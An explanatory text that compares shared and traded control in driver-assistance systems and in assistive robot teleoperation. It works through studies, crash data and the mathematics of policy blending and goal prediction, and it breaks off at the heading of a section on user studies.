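In the example with the box, a driver who holds the wheel against stiff guidance applies a torque of 4.32 newton-metres. If the motor cuts out, that whole torque turns the wheel too far until the driver relaxes. If the motor cuts out in a bend while the guidance is supplying most of the torque, the driver's own torque is too small and the car runs wide. Softer guidance reduces both errors.

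In the experiment that supporters of shared control cite most often, Flemisch and colleagues (2008) simulated a sensor fault just before a curve, without any warning. Every driver whose car had been steering itself ran off the road, while the drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane.

Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) compared haptic guidance with full automation, which disconnected the driver's steering wheel, in simulated emergencies. The automation steered around a pedestrian, did nothing, or steered into oncoming traffic. When it worked correctly, full automation always avoided the pedestrian, but some drivers with haptic guidance hit the pedestrian because they still had to steer. Drivers with guidance had fewer collisions than those with disconnected wheels when the automation failed.

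De Winter combined these results for automation that steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into traffic in 1%. He expects 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies with full automation, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance. He adds that full automation would still do best if it steered wrongly in a quarter of emergencies. Together, these claims imply that drivers with strong guidance failed to correct at least 86% of the wrong turns, so they had little power to overrule the automation at that stiffness. If a is their collision rate when the automation is right and b the rate when it is wrong, then 990a + 10b = 55, and 750a + 250b must exceed full automation's 250 collisions, which requires b to be above 0.86.

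The calculation also covers only real emergencies, so unlike LeClair and colleagues' risk ratio for aircraft, it leaves out collisions that the system would cause by swerving needlessly.

### The Delft debate

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated shared and traded control in front of their students at Delft University of Technology for ten years before they wrote their arguments down. Their paper begins with six pitfalls of automation that de Winter collected from research on traded control.

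Three of the pitfalls concern the driver's *awareness*, *skill* and *workload*. A driver who only supervises may lose awareness of the traffic or of which mode the car is in, for example by believing that lane centring is on when it is off. The driver's skill may fade without practice, although the evidence for this is mostly correlational. Workload can become uneven, with long stretches of boredom and then a sudden emergency.

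The others concern how people use the system. In *behavioural adaptation*, people use a safety gain to get something else, such as speed. Ships sailed faster once they had radar, and drivers in a simulator went faster with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. *Misuse* means relying on automation too much. In one experiment, drivers who had used perfectly reliable automation braked later in a takeover than drivers whose automation had worked only half the time. *Disuse* means not using automation that would help, often because false alarms have annoyed the driver.

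Abbink argues that these pitfalls come from the decision to trade control and that haptic sharing avoids or reduces them, but De Winter disagrees about nearly every pitfall.

| Pitfall | Abbink's case for haptic sharing | De Winter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lost awareness | The driver always feels what the automation is doing | The forces are sometimes too weak to feel, so the driver may not know whether the system is on |
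| Lost skill | The driver keeps steering | Physical guidance can hamper learning, and its long-term effects may be worse than those of trading |
| Unbalanced workload | The driver always has something to do | Real systems add status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings, which raise workload |
| Behavioural adaptation | It still happens, but designers can counter it | Drivers went faster with guidance, and a speed limiter would solve the problem more directly |
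| Misuse | Drivers feel the system's limits and cannot let go | Crashes from overreliance are rare, and engineers learn from each one |
| Disuse | Continuous forces replace irritating alerts | Opposing torques annoy drivers, who then switch the system off |

Abbink's argument assumes that cars still need a human because they cannot yet drive everywhere, and that the law holds that human responsible when the automation fails. Traded control works in airliners, he says, because airlines select and train their pilots and put two in each cockpit, and because pilots usually have far more time to react than drivers, who are amateurs and have only seconds. Abbink accepts that trading control becomes the better choice once automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is on.

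De Winter argues that keeping the driver in the loop mostly preserves the driver's mistakes. In measurements, guidance improves accuracy by a few centimetres in tasks that machines already do better than people. Conflicts are also unavoidable, because no program can predict the driver's intentions perfectly. If the automation starts to overtake while the driver wants to stay in the lane, the two will push the wheel in opposite directions. Drivers of cars already on sale trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because lane-keeping assistance was uncomfortable. De Winter considers silent failures just before a curve too rare to decide whether the driver should stay in the loop, given that road crashes kill 1.35 million people a year and many of the causes are as ordinary as a driver running a red light.

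De Winter's best example of successful traded control is automatic emergency braking. Abbink excludes it from the debate because it acts only when a crash is about 0.8 seconds away and the driver can no longer prevent it. He says nobody keeps a foot on the accelerator and trusts the emergency brake. De Winter calls this exclusion a debating trick, but emergency braking does differ from ordinary traded driving in the direction of the handover. It passes control from a person who has failed to act to a machine that is always ready, whereas a takeover request passes control to a person who may be looking at a phone. The success of emergency braking is therefore weak evidence about takeover requests.

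Petermeijer closes the debate by pointing out gaps in both arguments. Abbink has little evidence that a driver with hands on the wheel is also paying attention. De Winter blames human error for nearly all crashes, but this partly reflects laws that make the driver responsible for whatever happens. In Petermeijer's own test-track study, sharing and trading used the same control program, which steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers took over when trading control, which switched the automation off, whereas when sharing it they corrected the path but had to push against the motor. Both were a nuisance, but the drivers preferred sharing.

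There is agreement that the choice between trading and sharing control depends on how complex the environment is. On a simple road, such as a motorway in good weather, the automation rarely fails and can ask for help early, so trading control works better. In moderately complex traffic, it may fail without warning, and a driver who already has hands on the wheel can correct it at once. In a crowded city centre, even shared control may fail, and the driver should steer manually.

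The earlier a car warns its driver, the farther ahead it must detect trouble. The Mercedes-Benz Level 3 system that the debaters discuss gives ten seconds' notice and works at up to 60 kilometres per hour, so at its top speed it must detect trouble about 170 metres ahead. At 130 kilometres per hour, the same notice would require about 360 metres. Extra time helps drivers, according to SWOV's *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a summary of a simulator study by the Dutch road-safety institute.

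The proposal is still a hypothesis, and de Winter and colleagues' curves for it are not based on data. It also has no independent measure of complexity. If "moderately complex" means only that the automation sometimes fails without warning, the rule is nearly true by definition, and the boundary moves whenever the software improves.

### Comparing the two directly

Researchers have seldom compared sharing control with trading it. De Winter and colleagues cite a review that found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a Level 3 system, but they name only two earlier studies that compared sharing and trading.

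In *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* (Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2020), thirty people sat in a simulated car that drove itself while they did something else. A takeover request then gave them five or seven seconds to avoid a stationary car in their lane. Each person did this ten times with an abrupt switch to manual steering and ten times with haptic guidance that helped with the lane change.

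With guidance, drivers turned the wheel more gently and kept more lengthwise distance from the stationary car, but passed closer to its side. The questionnaires showed no significant differences, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that drivers took over equally quickly in both modes. Van Dintel and colleagues conclude that guidance steadies the steering after a handover but slightly hinders drivers from taking their preferred path.

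This experiment tested how to return control to the driver, since the car had been driving itself in both conditions. It did not test whether people who had shared the steering throughout would have noticed the stationary car sooner, which is the benefit Abbink expects. The guidance was also designed to help with the manoeuvre the driver needed to make, so the results provide little evidence about guidance that pulls toward the obstacle.

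### The crash record

Crash statistics now allow a better comparison of the systems that manufacturers sell, and automatic emergency braking has the strongest record. Mueller cites an IIHS study in which collision warnings combined with automatic braking halved rear-end crashes, while warnings alone cut them by 27%. Braking systems that recognise pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, though they can perform poorly in the dark. In 2023, researchers checked more than 2,000 cars arriving at dealerships and found emergency braking switched on in 93% of them. Among cars that had only a lane-departure warning, 57% had it switched on.

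In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new light vehicles by September 2029. It has since proposed a delay until 2031. Twenty manufacturers had already volunteered to fit less demanding versions, and on 2 December 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) announced that they had met the last target.

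Partial automation has no comparable record. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared crash rates per mile for Nissan and BMW cars with and without it, using police reports from 17 US states. The Nissan results appear to favour partial automation. IIHS (2024) reports that the Nissan Rogue had 49% fewer rear-end crashes with collision warning and emergency braking than with no such systems, 54% fewer when it also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% fewer with the full partial automation package. The difference between 54% and 62% means that cars with the full package had about 17% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with everything but lane centring.

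But the same advantage appeared on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would rarely use the automation. Something else about the cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Headlights may be one reason, because Rogues with the package were more likely to have good ones and the gap was widest at night. For BMW, Cicchino could study only crashes in which the car left its lane, and found no significant effect of partial automation.

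The study is limited because it has no data on whether drivers had switched the system on, only on whether their cars had it, and because its newest cars date from 2019. The systems also work mainly on roads that are already fairly safe. Mueller cites an IIHS estimate that perfect automation of every mile on US interstates would prevent at most 17% of crash deaths.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 show that a car's automation and the driver supervising it can fail at the same time. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) describes two Ford Mustang Mach-Es that were using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system. In San Antonio, one hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, the other hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and killed both of their drivers. Investigators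 found no record of braking or steering by either Mach-E or its driver before impact.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving when the car was travelling above 65 miles per hour. Bridges and road signs can look like stopped cars to the sensors, and Ford wanted to avoid unnecessary sudden braking. The emergency brake was a separate system, but it needed high confidence that the hazard was real. The driver was therefore the main safeguard, and a camera checked whether the driver was watching the road. It gave an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a brief glance at the road restarted the count. A car at 75 miles per hour travels about 170 metres in that time. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably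 using a phone, so the automation was only part of the cause.

Better emergency braking might have helped more than better supervision. The new NHTSA standard requires cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the Honda at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to meet that requirement. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from roughly 76% to less than 1%.

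BlueCruise already allows a limited form of sharing called "cooperative steering", in which the driver can move the car within its lane without switching the automation off. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, Nissan, Tesla and General Motors cars. Only the Ford and Nissan systems worked this way at the time, but most owners in every group thought that theirs did. In situations that would make most drivers nervous, owners of cooperative systems were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

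These are answers to a questionnaire, and what drivers do over time may be less encouraging. De Winter counts Volvo's Pilot Assist, which requires hands on the wheel, as haptic shared control. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, ten people who drove with it for a month were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel by the end as at the start. The sample is small, but the finding goes against Abbink's expectation that guidance keeps drivers involved.

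Raw crash counts cannot show which Level 2 design is safest. Manufacturers must report serious crashes to NHTSA if the automation was on within 30 seconds of impact. The NTSB found that Tesla had filed 2,439 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. However, Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum. The counts also don't include the miles driven with each system, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

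Waymo, which runs driverless taxis at Level 4, does publish its mileage. Mueller describes a 2026 IIHS study that compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities and years. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The taxis operate only in areas the company has chosen, so these figures do not apply to a private car that must be able to go anywhere. But the figures weaken Abbink's premise that cars will need a driver's input for the foreseeable future. His argument for shared control still applies to the Level 2 cars that most manufacturers now sell, because their drivers remain responsible for every crash.

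## Blending a person's command with a robot's prediction

A driver with haptic guidance changes the blending weight by gripping the steering wheel harder or letting go. When a person operates a robot arm from a distance, a program usually sets the weight. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) gave an influential account of how a program can do this in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, which came from work at Carnegie Mellon University on HERB, a robot that people controlled by moving their own arms. They divided assistance into two steps. The robot first predicts which object the person is reaching for and how its arm should move there. It then takes a weighted average of U, the arm position the person asks for next, and P, the position the robot predicts it should take next. They call this *policy blending* and propose that α, the weight on P, depend on how reliable the prediction is.

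### Predicting the target

The simplest prediction is the object nearest to the person's hand. Dragan and Srinivasa call this "amnesic", because it ignores everything the person did before the present moment. Their memory-based alternative compares the person's path so far with the best path to each object. For a possible target G,

probability of G ∝ (initial probability of G) × exp(−detour to G)

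where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the cost of a path is its length, the detour is the length of the path so far, plus the shortest way from there to G, minus the shortest way to G from the start.

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0) on a table, with positions in centimetres. A bottle stands at (30, 40) and a box at (80, 0). The person wants the box and has moved straight to (30, 0). The bottle is now 40 centimetres away and the box 50, so amnesic prediction picks the bottle. But the route from the start to the bottle through (30, 0) is 70 centimetres long, a detour of 20 compared with the direct route of 50. The route to the box has no detour. If every 10 centimetres of detour divides the probability by e (about 2.7), and both objects were equally likely at first, the probability of the box is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

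Dragan and Srinivasa ran both methods on recorded arm movements and measured how much of the time each one picked the correct object. The memory-based method did significantly better. The test favoured it because the target was always the farther of two objects, but they estimate that it would still do better after correcting for this. When two objects lie in line and the person's path bends slightly, the method tends to pick the farther one by mistake. It also made errors when some people moved one joint at a time, which does not fit a model based on short paths.

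Once the robot has chosen an object, it plans a path to it, and P is the next point on that path. The robot therefore always assists toward a single target, whereas some later systems can help before identifying which target the person wants.

### Timid and aggressive rules

To set α, Dragan and Srinivasa used a simple measure of confidence:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

The distance d runs from the person's hand to the predicted object, and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. The study compared two rules for turning the confidence c into a blending weight α. The *timid* rule raises α as confidence grows but caps it below 1, so the person always keeps some control. The *aggressive* rule gives the robot full control as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

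In the example with the bottle and the box, let D be 80 centimetres, the timid cap 0.4 and the aggressive threshold 0.3. The hand is at (30, 0). The table shows what happens if the robot wrongly predicts the bottle, and if it correctly predicts the box but the person's hand is unsteady. Velocities are in centimetres per second.

| | Robot predicts the bottle (wrong) | Robot predicts the box (right) |
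|---|---|---|
| Confidence c | 1 − 40/80 = 0.5 | 1 − 50/80 = 0.375 |
| Person's command | (10, 0) | (8, 6) |
| Robot's command | (0, 10) | (10, 0) |
| Timid rule | α = 0.4, arm moves at (6, 4) | α = 0.375, arm moves at (8.75, 3.75) |
| Aggressive rule | α = 1, arm moves at (0, 10) | α = 1, arm moves at (10, 0) |

When the prediction is right, the aggressive rule removes the whole error and the timid rule removes only part of it. When the prediction is wrong, the aggressive rule sends the arm straight to the bottle, while the timid rule still lets it move toward the box. The wrong prediction has the higher confidence here because the formula measures only how close the object is.

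Blending can stop the arm when the two commands oppose each other. If the person commands 10 to the right, the robot commands 10 to the left and α is 0.5, the result is zero. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, except in two artificial cases, the person can always escape the standstill by giving a different command. In one case, the robot opposes every command with exactly the weight that cancels it. In the other, the robot has full control and commands no movement whatever the person does. But the proof guarantees only that the arm can move. Under the aggressive rule, it may move toward the wrong object while the person has no influence on it.

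### The HERB study

Eight students took part in the study, four women and four men. A sensor tracked each student's body, and the position of the arm served as the command U. The table always held two objects, and the student had to make HERB grasp the farther one. In the trials with a correct prediction, the experimenters told the robot which object this was. In the others, the robot used amnesic prediction and headed for the nearer object until the student's arm was closer to the farther one. The hard tasks placed the target at the limit of the interface's reach. Every student tried both rules on all four kinds of task.

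Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and a wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds. The aggressive rule was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid rule overall, but this gap varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Faster rule | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, right prediction | About equal | Opinions divided |
| Easy, wrong prediction | Timid | Timid |
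| Hard, right prediction | Aggressive, for every student | Aggressive |
| Hard, wrong prediction | Timid | Timid |

The overall average depends on how often the robot is wrong, and the study made it wrong half the time by design. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that the aggressive rule would be faster overall if fewer than 16% of predictions were wrong. This threshold also allows a rough estimate of the time saved or lost with each prediction. If the aggressive rule saves g seconds when the prediction is right and loses l seconds when it is wrong, breaking even at 16% means that 0.84g = 0.16l. The average loss of 19.4 seconds means that (l − g)/2 = 19.4. Solving these gives a saving of about 9 seconds and a loss of about 48, so one wrong prediction cancels the time saved by about five correct ones.

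These numbers come from only eight students. The test for whether difficulty changed the combined effect of rule and prediction was not significant (p = 0.11), so the best evidence for the aggressive rule on hard tasks is that all eight students were faster with it. The study also didn't test HERB working alone. When the prediction is right, the aggressive rule gives the robot full control for the last part of the reach, so a robot that already knew the target might have done just as well without the student.

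Students mostly preferred the faster rule. But on easy tasks with a right prediction, some chose the timid rule, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements under the aggressive rule without realising that they were no longer controlling it. People can therefore feel in control when they have none, as long as the robot does what they intended. Dragan and Srinivasa report in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a short paper on the same study, that students who had seen the robot make a mistake stopped trusting the aggressive rule and could not tell from the robot's movements whether it was right.

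Assistance also changes the behaviour the robot uses to make its predictions. Under the aggressive rule, students moved less precisely, which made their target harder to predict. But when the robot headed for the wrong object, they quickly moved against it. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could detect this opposition early and give control back.

### Blending as a common description

*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) presents policy blending as a common description of many existing techniques. Their 2012 paper shows how it applies to particular techniques. Some systems push a robot away from obstacles with an artificial repulsive force, which amounts to blending the person's command with an avoidance command at a constant α. For a virtual fixture that guides the hand along a path, P is the person's command projected onto the path, and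 α is the stiffness of the guide. When a robot takes over near the target and completes the grasp, α switches from 0 to 1.

The common description helped them explain two studies that seemed to conflict. You and Hauser found that users preferred a fully autonomous mode, while Kim and colleagues found that users preferred manual control. The first study used a complex planning problem that was much faster with autonomy, and the second used grasping tasks that took about as long in either mode. This matches the HERB results, where students agreed on the hard tasks and disagreed on the easy ones. The 2013 paper concludes that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user.

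The formula is general partly because it leaves much unspecified. For example, a safety filter that changes a command of (10, 3) to (4, 3) because of a wall is also a blend, with a robot command of (0, 3) and α = 0.6. But a designer can find this α only after working out the safe speed some other way. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) warns that the formula's simplicity is deceptive. Computing α is usually the hard part, because it depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and the uncertainty of the robot's own policy.

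Confidence is hard to measure. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) criticises both usual measures. Distance ignores the history of the person's movements. The probability of the most likely target can be high only because the other targets on the robot's list fit even worse. If the person in the example were reaching for a napkin beyond the box, and the napkin were not on the list, the box would still get a probability of 88%. The paper proposes to base the weight on how well the best target explains what the person has done. If no target explained it well, the robot would leave most of the control to the person.

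### Trautman's objection

In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) questions the use of averaging. He mainly considers vehicles that carry their operator through a crowd, such as powered wheelchairs. Wheelchair designers had widely adopted linear blending, and much of their research went into new rules of thumb for choosing the weights. Trautman instead starts from probabilities and asks when they lead to a weighted average.

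His model multiplies three quantities. One is the probability that the person wants a given path. Another scores how safe and efficient each path is for the robot, given how the people nearby are likely to move. The last one, which he calls "agreeability", is high when the robot's path f is close to the person's path h:

agreeability = exp(−(h − f)²/2γ)

The smaller γ is, the more closely the robot must match the person. The system then finds the combination with the highest product and carries out the robot's part of it.

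Linear blending follows from this model under two simplifications. The system takes the person's command h literally, as the one path the person wants. It also replaces the robot's distribution with a single Gaussian, or bell curve, which has its peak at the robot's preferred path r and a variance of σ. (Trautman uses σ for the variance, although many authors use it for the standard deviation.) The system must then find the path f that maximises

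exp(−(f − h)²/2γ) × exp(−(f − r)²/2σ)

The product is largest where the sum of the two squared terms is smallest. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives

(f − h)/γ + (f − r)/σ = 0

and solving for f gives

f = [σ/(σ + γ)]·h + [γ/(σ + γ)]·r

This is the blending formula with α = γ/(σ + γ). For γ = 1 and σ = 3, the person's command has a weight of 3/4 and the robot's has 1/4. A larger σ means the robot has less reason to keep to its preferred path, so the formula gives its command less weight. To this extent the derivation supports weights based on confidence. It also shows that such weights assume each party has one preferred path and that paths between the two are acceptable compromises.

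An obstacle breaks this assumption. Suppose a pillar ahead blocks every direction from 12 degrees left to 12 degrees right. The person steers 20 degrees to the left, and the robot plans to pass 20 degrees to the right. Both choices are safe, but with equal weights the wheelchair drives straight into the pillar. With the weights from the derivation, and left counted as negative, the direction is

0.75 × (−20) + 0.25 × 20 = −10

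which is 10 degrees to the left and still hits it. Every α between 0.2 and 0.8 leads to a collision. With α below 0.2, the person gets almost no help. With α above 0.8, the robot forces someone who had chosen a safe route over to the other side.

The robot's real distribution has two peaks here, one on each side of the pillar, and linear blending keeps only the higher one. Trautman's method keeps both until it has accounted for the person's command. With angles in tens of degrees, γ = 1 and a variance of 0.25 around each peak, agreeability makes the right-hand peak about 600 times smaller relative to the left-hand one. Unless the right-hand peak was hundreds of times higher to begin with, the wheelchair goes left with the person. If the person steers straight at the pillar instead, the product is highest 16 degrees to one side, which is enough to miss the pillar.

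Trautman's general theorem states that linear blending is suboptimal whenever the person's distribution or the robot's has more than one peak. It applies to any measure of agreeability, but it has several assumptions:

- The best action is, by definition, the one that maximises the product. The theorem therefore shows that blending falls short of this model's optimum, which may differ from what would be best for an actual user.
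- The distributions must describe the person and the crowd correctly. A system that misjudges them can maximise the product and still crash.
- The blend uses only the highest peak of each distribution. Trautman accepts that averaging is optimal when these two peaks happen to lie close together, so the theorem describes the general case and has exceptions.

Trautman's second objection applies directly to the predict-then-blend method. HERB uses the person's movements to predict the target, then uses the latest movement again as U in the blend. In a statistical model, this counts the same evidence twice. Trautman would instead draw several possible paths from the model of the person, work out the robot's distribution for each, add these distributions, weighted by probability, and carry out the best path. The objection is weaker if α is only a way to divide control, because a designer may have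 good reasons to let the person influence both steps.

Trautman ran no experiments, and each of his examples covers a single decision. A real user who sees the wheelchair turn toward a pillar will steer harder, and the robot may change its plan as the angle changes. This could prevent many of the collisions, but the user would have to steer against the assistance to get past the pillar. A robot that correctly predicts which side the user will choose also avoids the problem, because both commands point the same way.

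### Alternatives to a single weight

Later methods change either how the robot sets the weight or how it uses the person's command. Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, deal with a conflict that arises near the target. People often bring the gripper into position first and turn it afterwards. A weight based on distance is already close to 1 by then, so the robot also controls the rotation before the person has started on it. Bowman and Zhang give each of the six dimensions of movement and rotation its own weight:

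α_i = H_i + B_i·(R_i − H_i)

R_i is the share of control the robot would normally get based on its progress in dimension i, and H_i is the share the person's own progress suggests. B_i is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how willing the person is to accept help, based on changes in their speed. If R is 0.9 for rotation, H is 0.3 and B is 0.5, the robot gets a weight of 0.6. If B falls to zero, the weight drops to 0.3.

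Ten volunteers moved kitchen utensils from a holder to a bin, both with this method and with a single weight. The experimenters added a time delay and errors in the robot's target position to make the task realistic. With separate weights, the volunteers finished significantly faster, and the robot's movements followed theirs more closely. They also succeeded more often, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.092). The method assumes that the robot and the person share a known target, so it deals with disagreement about how to reach that target. It doesn't solve Trautman's problem, because left and right lie in the same dimension, where the robot still averages the two commands.

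Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, address that problem more directly by giving control back to the person wherever the robot faces a choice. Their robot computes a direction of movement for every possible target, represents each direction as a bell curve wrapped around a circle, and adds the curves together. A single clear peak means that the directions agree or that one dominates. Several peaks indicate a *decision point*, such as an obstacle the robot could pass on either side or a position between two objects.

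A neural network learns the arbitration rule by reinforcement learning. At a decision point, the reward is higher the closer the network's action is to the person's command. Elsewhere, it is higher the closer the action is to the robot's command for the correct target, which is identified once the attempt is over. The reward also includes 10 points for reaching the target and a 10-point penalty for a collision. The network starts by giving the robot full control and learns when to shift some of it to the person. Because it outputs the combined action directly, it needs no formula for α.

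Oh and colleagues tested it only with simulated users. One of them always headed straight for the target, even when an obstacle was in the way.

| 15 attempts by the user who headed straight for the target | Successes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 11 | 7 |
| Network trained only on targets and collisions | 10 | 9 |
| Network also trained to return control at decision points | 13 | 2 |

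The differences are in the expected direction, but 15 attempts are too few to rule out chance. A simulated user also does not hesitate at a decision point or change its behaviour when the robot suddenly gives back control. The approach depends on the person making a good choice when the robot's help is weakest.

A third approach adjusts the person's command instead of averaging it with another one. In *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the robot multiplies the command by a matrix, which can stretch it in some directions and shrink it in others. The matrix depends on how quickly the robot's own policy changes around the current position. In open space, the policy changes little and the command passes through almost unaltered. Near an obstacle, the matrix might leave sideways movement alone and reduce forward movement to a quarter, which turns a command of (10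 sideways, 8 forward) into (10, 2). If the person commands no movement, the arm stays still. As long as the matrix is positive definite, as the theory requires, the adjusted command also never points against the person's command.

Sixteen people used a joystick to make a simulated arm pick up an object and carry it past a pole. Each tried the matrix method, unassisted control, simple obstacle avoidance and the timid blend from the HERB study. They took 12.7 seconds on average with the matrix method and 15.2 with the timid blend. Their closest approach to the pole averaged 7.4 and 6.6 centimetres, respectively. The disagreement between command and movement was 0.066 with the matrix method and 0.192 with the blend, where 0 means that the arm moved exactly in the commanded direction. When two objects stood close together, the blend often pulled toward the wrong one and participants had to steer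 against it. The matrix method also uses predictions of the target, but it leaves the person with more control when those predictions are uncertain. Participants were not asked how much in control they felt.

Some designs avoid averaging motor commands in other ways. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* describes a robot arm that follows a field of arrows leading to the target. When the operator pushes the arm off its path, it follows the arrows from its new position, so there is no α to choose. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* combines the person's input with the robot's to choose a wheelchair's next nearby destination. This is meant to make the wheelchair more responsive in cluttered places, where conventional assistance tends to take control away from the person.

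### Constants chosen by hand

Weighted averages remain common despite these alternatives. In their survey, Hagenow and colleagues found four to eight papers that blend inputs each year from 2020 to 2024. Many of the systems also depend on constants that their designers chose by trial and error or judgement. Bowman and Zhang still had to tune the curves that set their weights and the filter that smooths sudden changes.

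Pappas, Chiou and colleagues (2020), in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots*, used the simplest constant, α = 0.5, which they say they chose heuristically. Their program searches for gaps between obstacles and averages its own steering and speed with the operator's. Blending fails most plainly in Trautman's example when the weights are equal, since a left turn and an equal right turn cancel out. Even so, Pappas and colleagues report that operators in a simulated disaster area drove more safely and finished sooner than without assistance. The operator and the program may seldom choose opposite sides, or operators may correct the course in time.

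A more elaborate rule does not remove the need for such choices. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, blend a person's corrections with the actions of a learned robot policy, using separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation. Each weight moves toward a target value of

α = f(S)·f(C), where f(w) = 1/(1 + exp(−10·(w − M − 0.5)))

S measures how similar the two commands are in direction, C is the policy's confidence, and M is how hard the person pushes the controls, from 0 to 1. The 10 and the 0.5 are fixed constants. The robot's share falls when the commands differ, when the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, or when the person pushes hard.

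The rule is for handling objects, but applying it to Trautman's pillar example shows how much the constants can matter. The two commands differ by 40 degrees, which gives a similarity of 0.77. If the policy is fully confident and the person pushes at a fifth of full strength, α is about 0.63, and the robot heads 5 degrees to the right, into the pillar. If the person pushes at full strength, α is almost zero and the robot follows the person's safe route. With the gentle push, changing the constant from 0.5 to 0.8 would also lower α to about 0.04, and the robot would pass safely on the left.

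## Helping a person whose goal is uncertain

A system that predicts one object and then blends its commands with the person's gives little help until it is confident of its prediction. On a crowded table, that may happen only when the person has almost reached the object. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) proposed that the robot instead help toward every likely goal at once. Some movements are useful whichever object the person wants, and the robot can make those straight away.

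### The hidden goal

The method treats assistance as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for making decisions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the positions of the robot's arm and the objects are known, and only the person's goal is hidden. The method assumes that the goal stays fixed. Each joystick command is evidence about the goal, and the robot keeps a probability for every object on its list.

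To use this evidence, the robot needs a model of how people choose commands. Javdani and colleagues assume a *noisily rational* user, who usually gives commands that lead efficiently to the goal but sometimes errs, with costly errors less likely than cheap ones. They count costs instead of rewards, so lower values are better. For a goal g,

probability of a command ∝ exp(−extra cost of the command for g)

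where the extra cost is how much longer the task would take after this command than after the best one. Bayes' rule then multiplies the earlier probability of each goal by the probability of the command under that goal, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Only the person's commands count as evidence of the person's goal. Many earlier predictors used the arm's starting and current positions. When the robot is helping, it causes part of that movement, so a robot that moved toward a cup would raise its estimate of the probability that the person wanted the cup.

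Suppose the woman in the wheelchair has two cups in front of her. With positions in centimetres, the gripper is at (0, 0) and the cups are at (−30, 40) and (30, 40), each 50 centimetres away. At first, she is equally likely to want either cup. She then commands a movement of 10 centimetres straight toward the left cup. This adds nothing to the route to the left cup and 8.2 centimetres to the route to the right one. If every 10 centimetres of extra distance divides the probability of a command by e, this command is about 2.3 times as likely if she wants the left cup. The probability becomes roughly 0.7 for the left cup and 0.3 for the right.

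The robot now chooses its own movement by averaging the remaining cost over the goals:

Q(a) = 0.7 × Q_left(a) + 0.3 × Q_right(a)

where Q_left(a) is the remaining cost if the robot makes movement a and the goal is the left cup. If the cost is simply distance, four possible movements compare as follows.

| Robot's movement | Distance to left cup | Distance to right cup | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
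| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 cm toward the left cup | 40 | 48.2 | 42.4 |
| 10 cm straight ahead | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| 10 cm ahead and slightly left | 40.8 | 44.8 | 42.0 |

The last movement has the lowest average, so the robot adds it to her command. A predict-then-blend system whose confidence is zero beyond 40 centimetres would not yet help her.

If the cups stood directly to the left and right of the gripper, no movement would bring it closer to both. The two pulls would partly cancel, leaving 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the robot would move left at 40% of its full speed. In such positions the method behaves much like blending based on confidence.

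Solving the decision problem exactly would mean planning for every command the person might give later and how each would change the probabilities, which takes too long for an arm that must respond at once. *Hindsight optimization* avoids this by assuming that the robot will learn the goal at the next step. The robot then needs only the best plan for each goal, and it averages the costs of these plans. The average is never higher than the true expected cost, because in reality the robot may have to act for some time without knowing the goal. With a simple distance-based cost, the program can update its probabilities and its movement 50 times a second.

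### Three user studies

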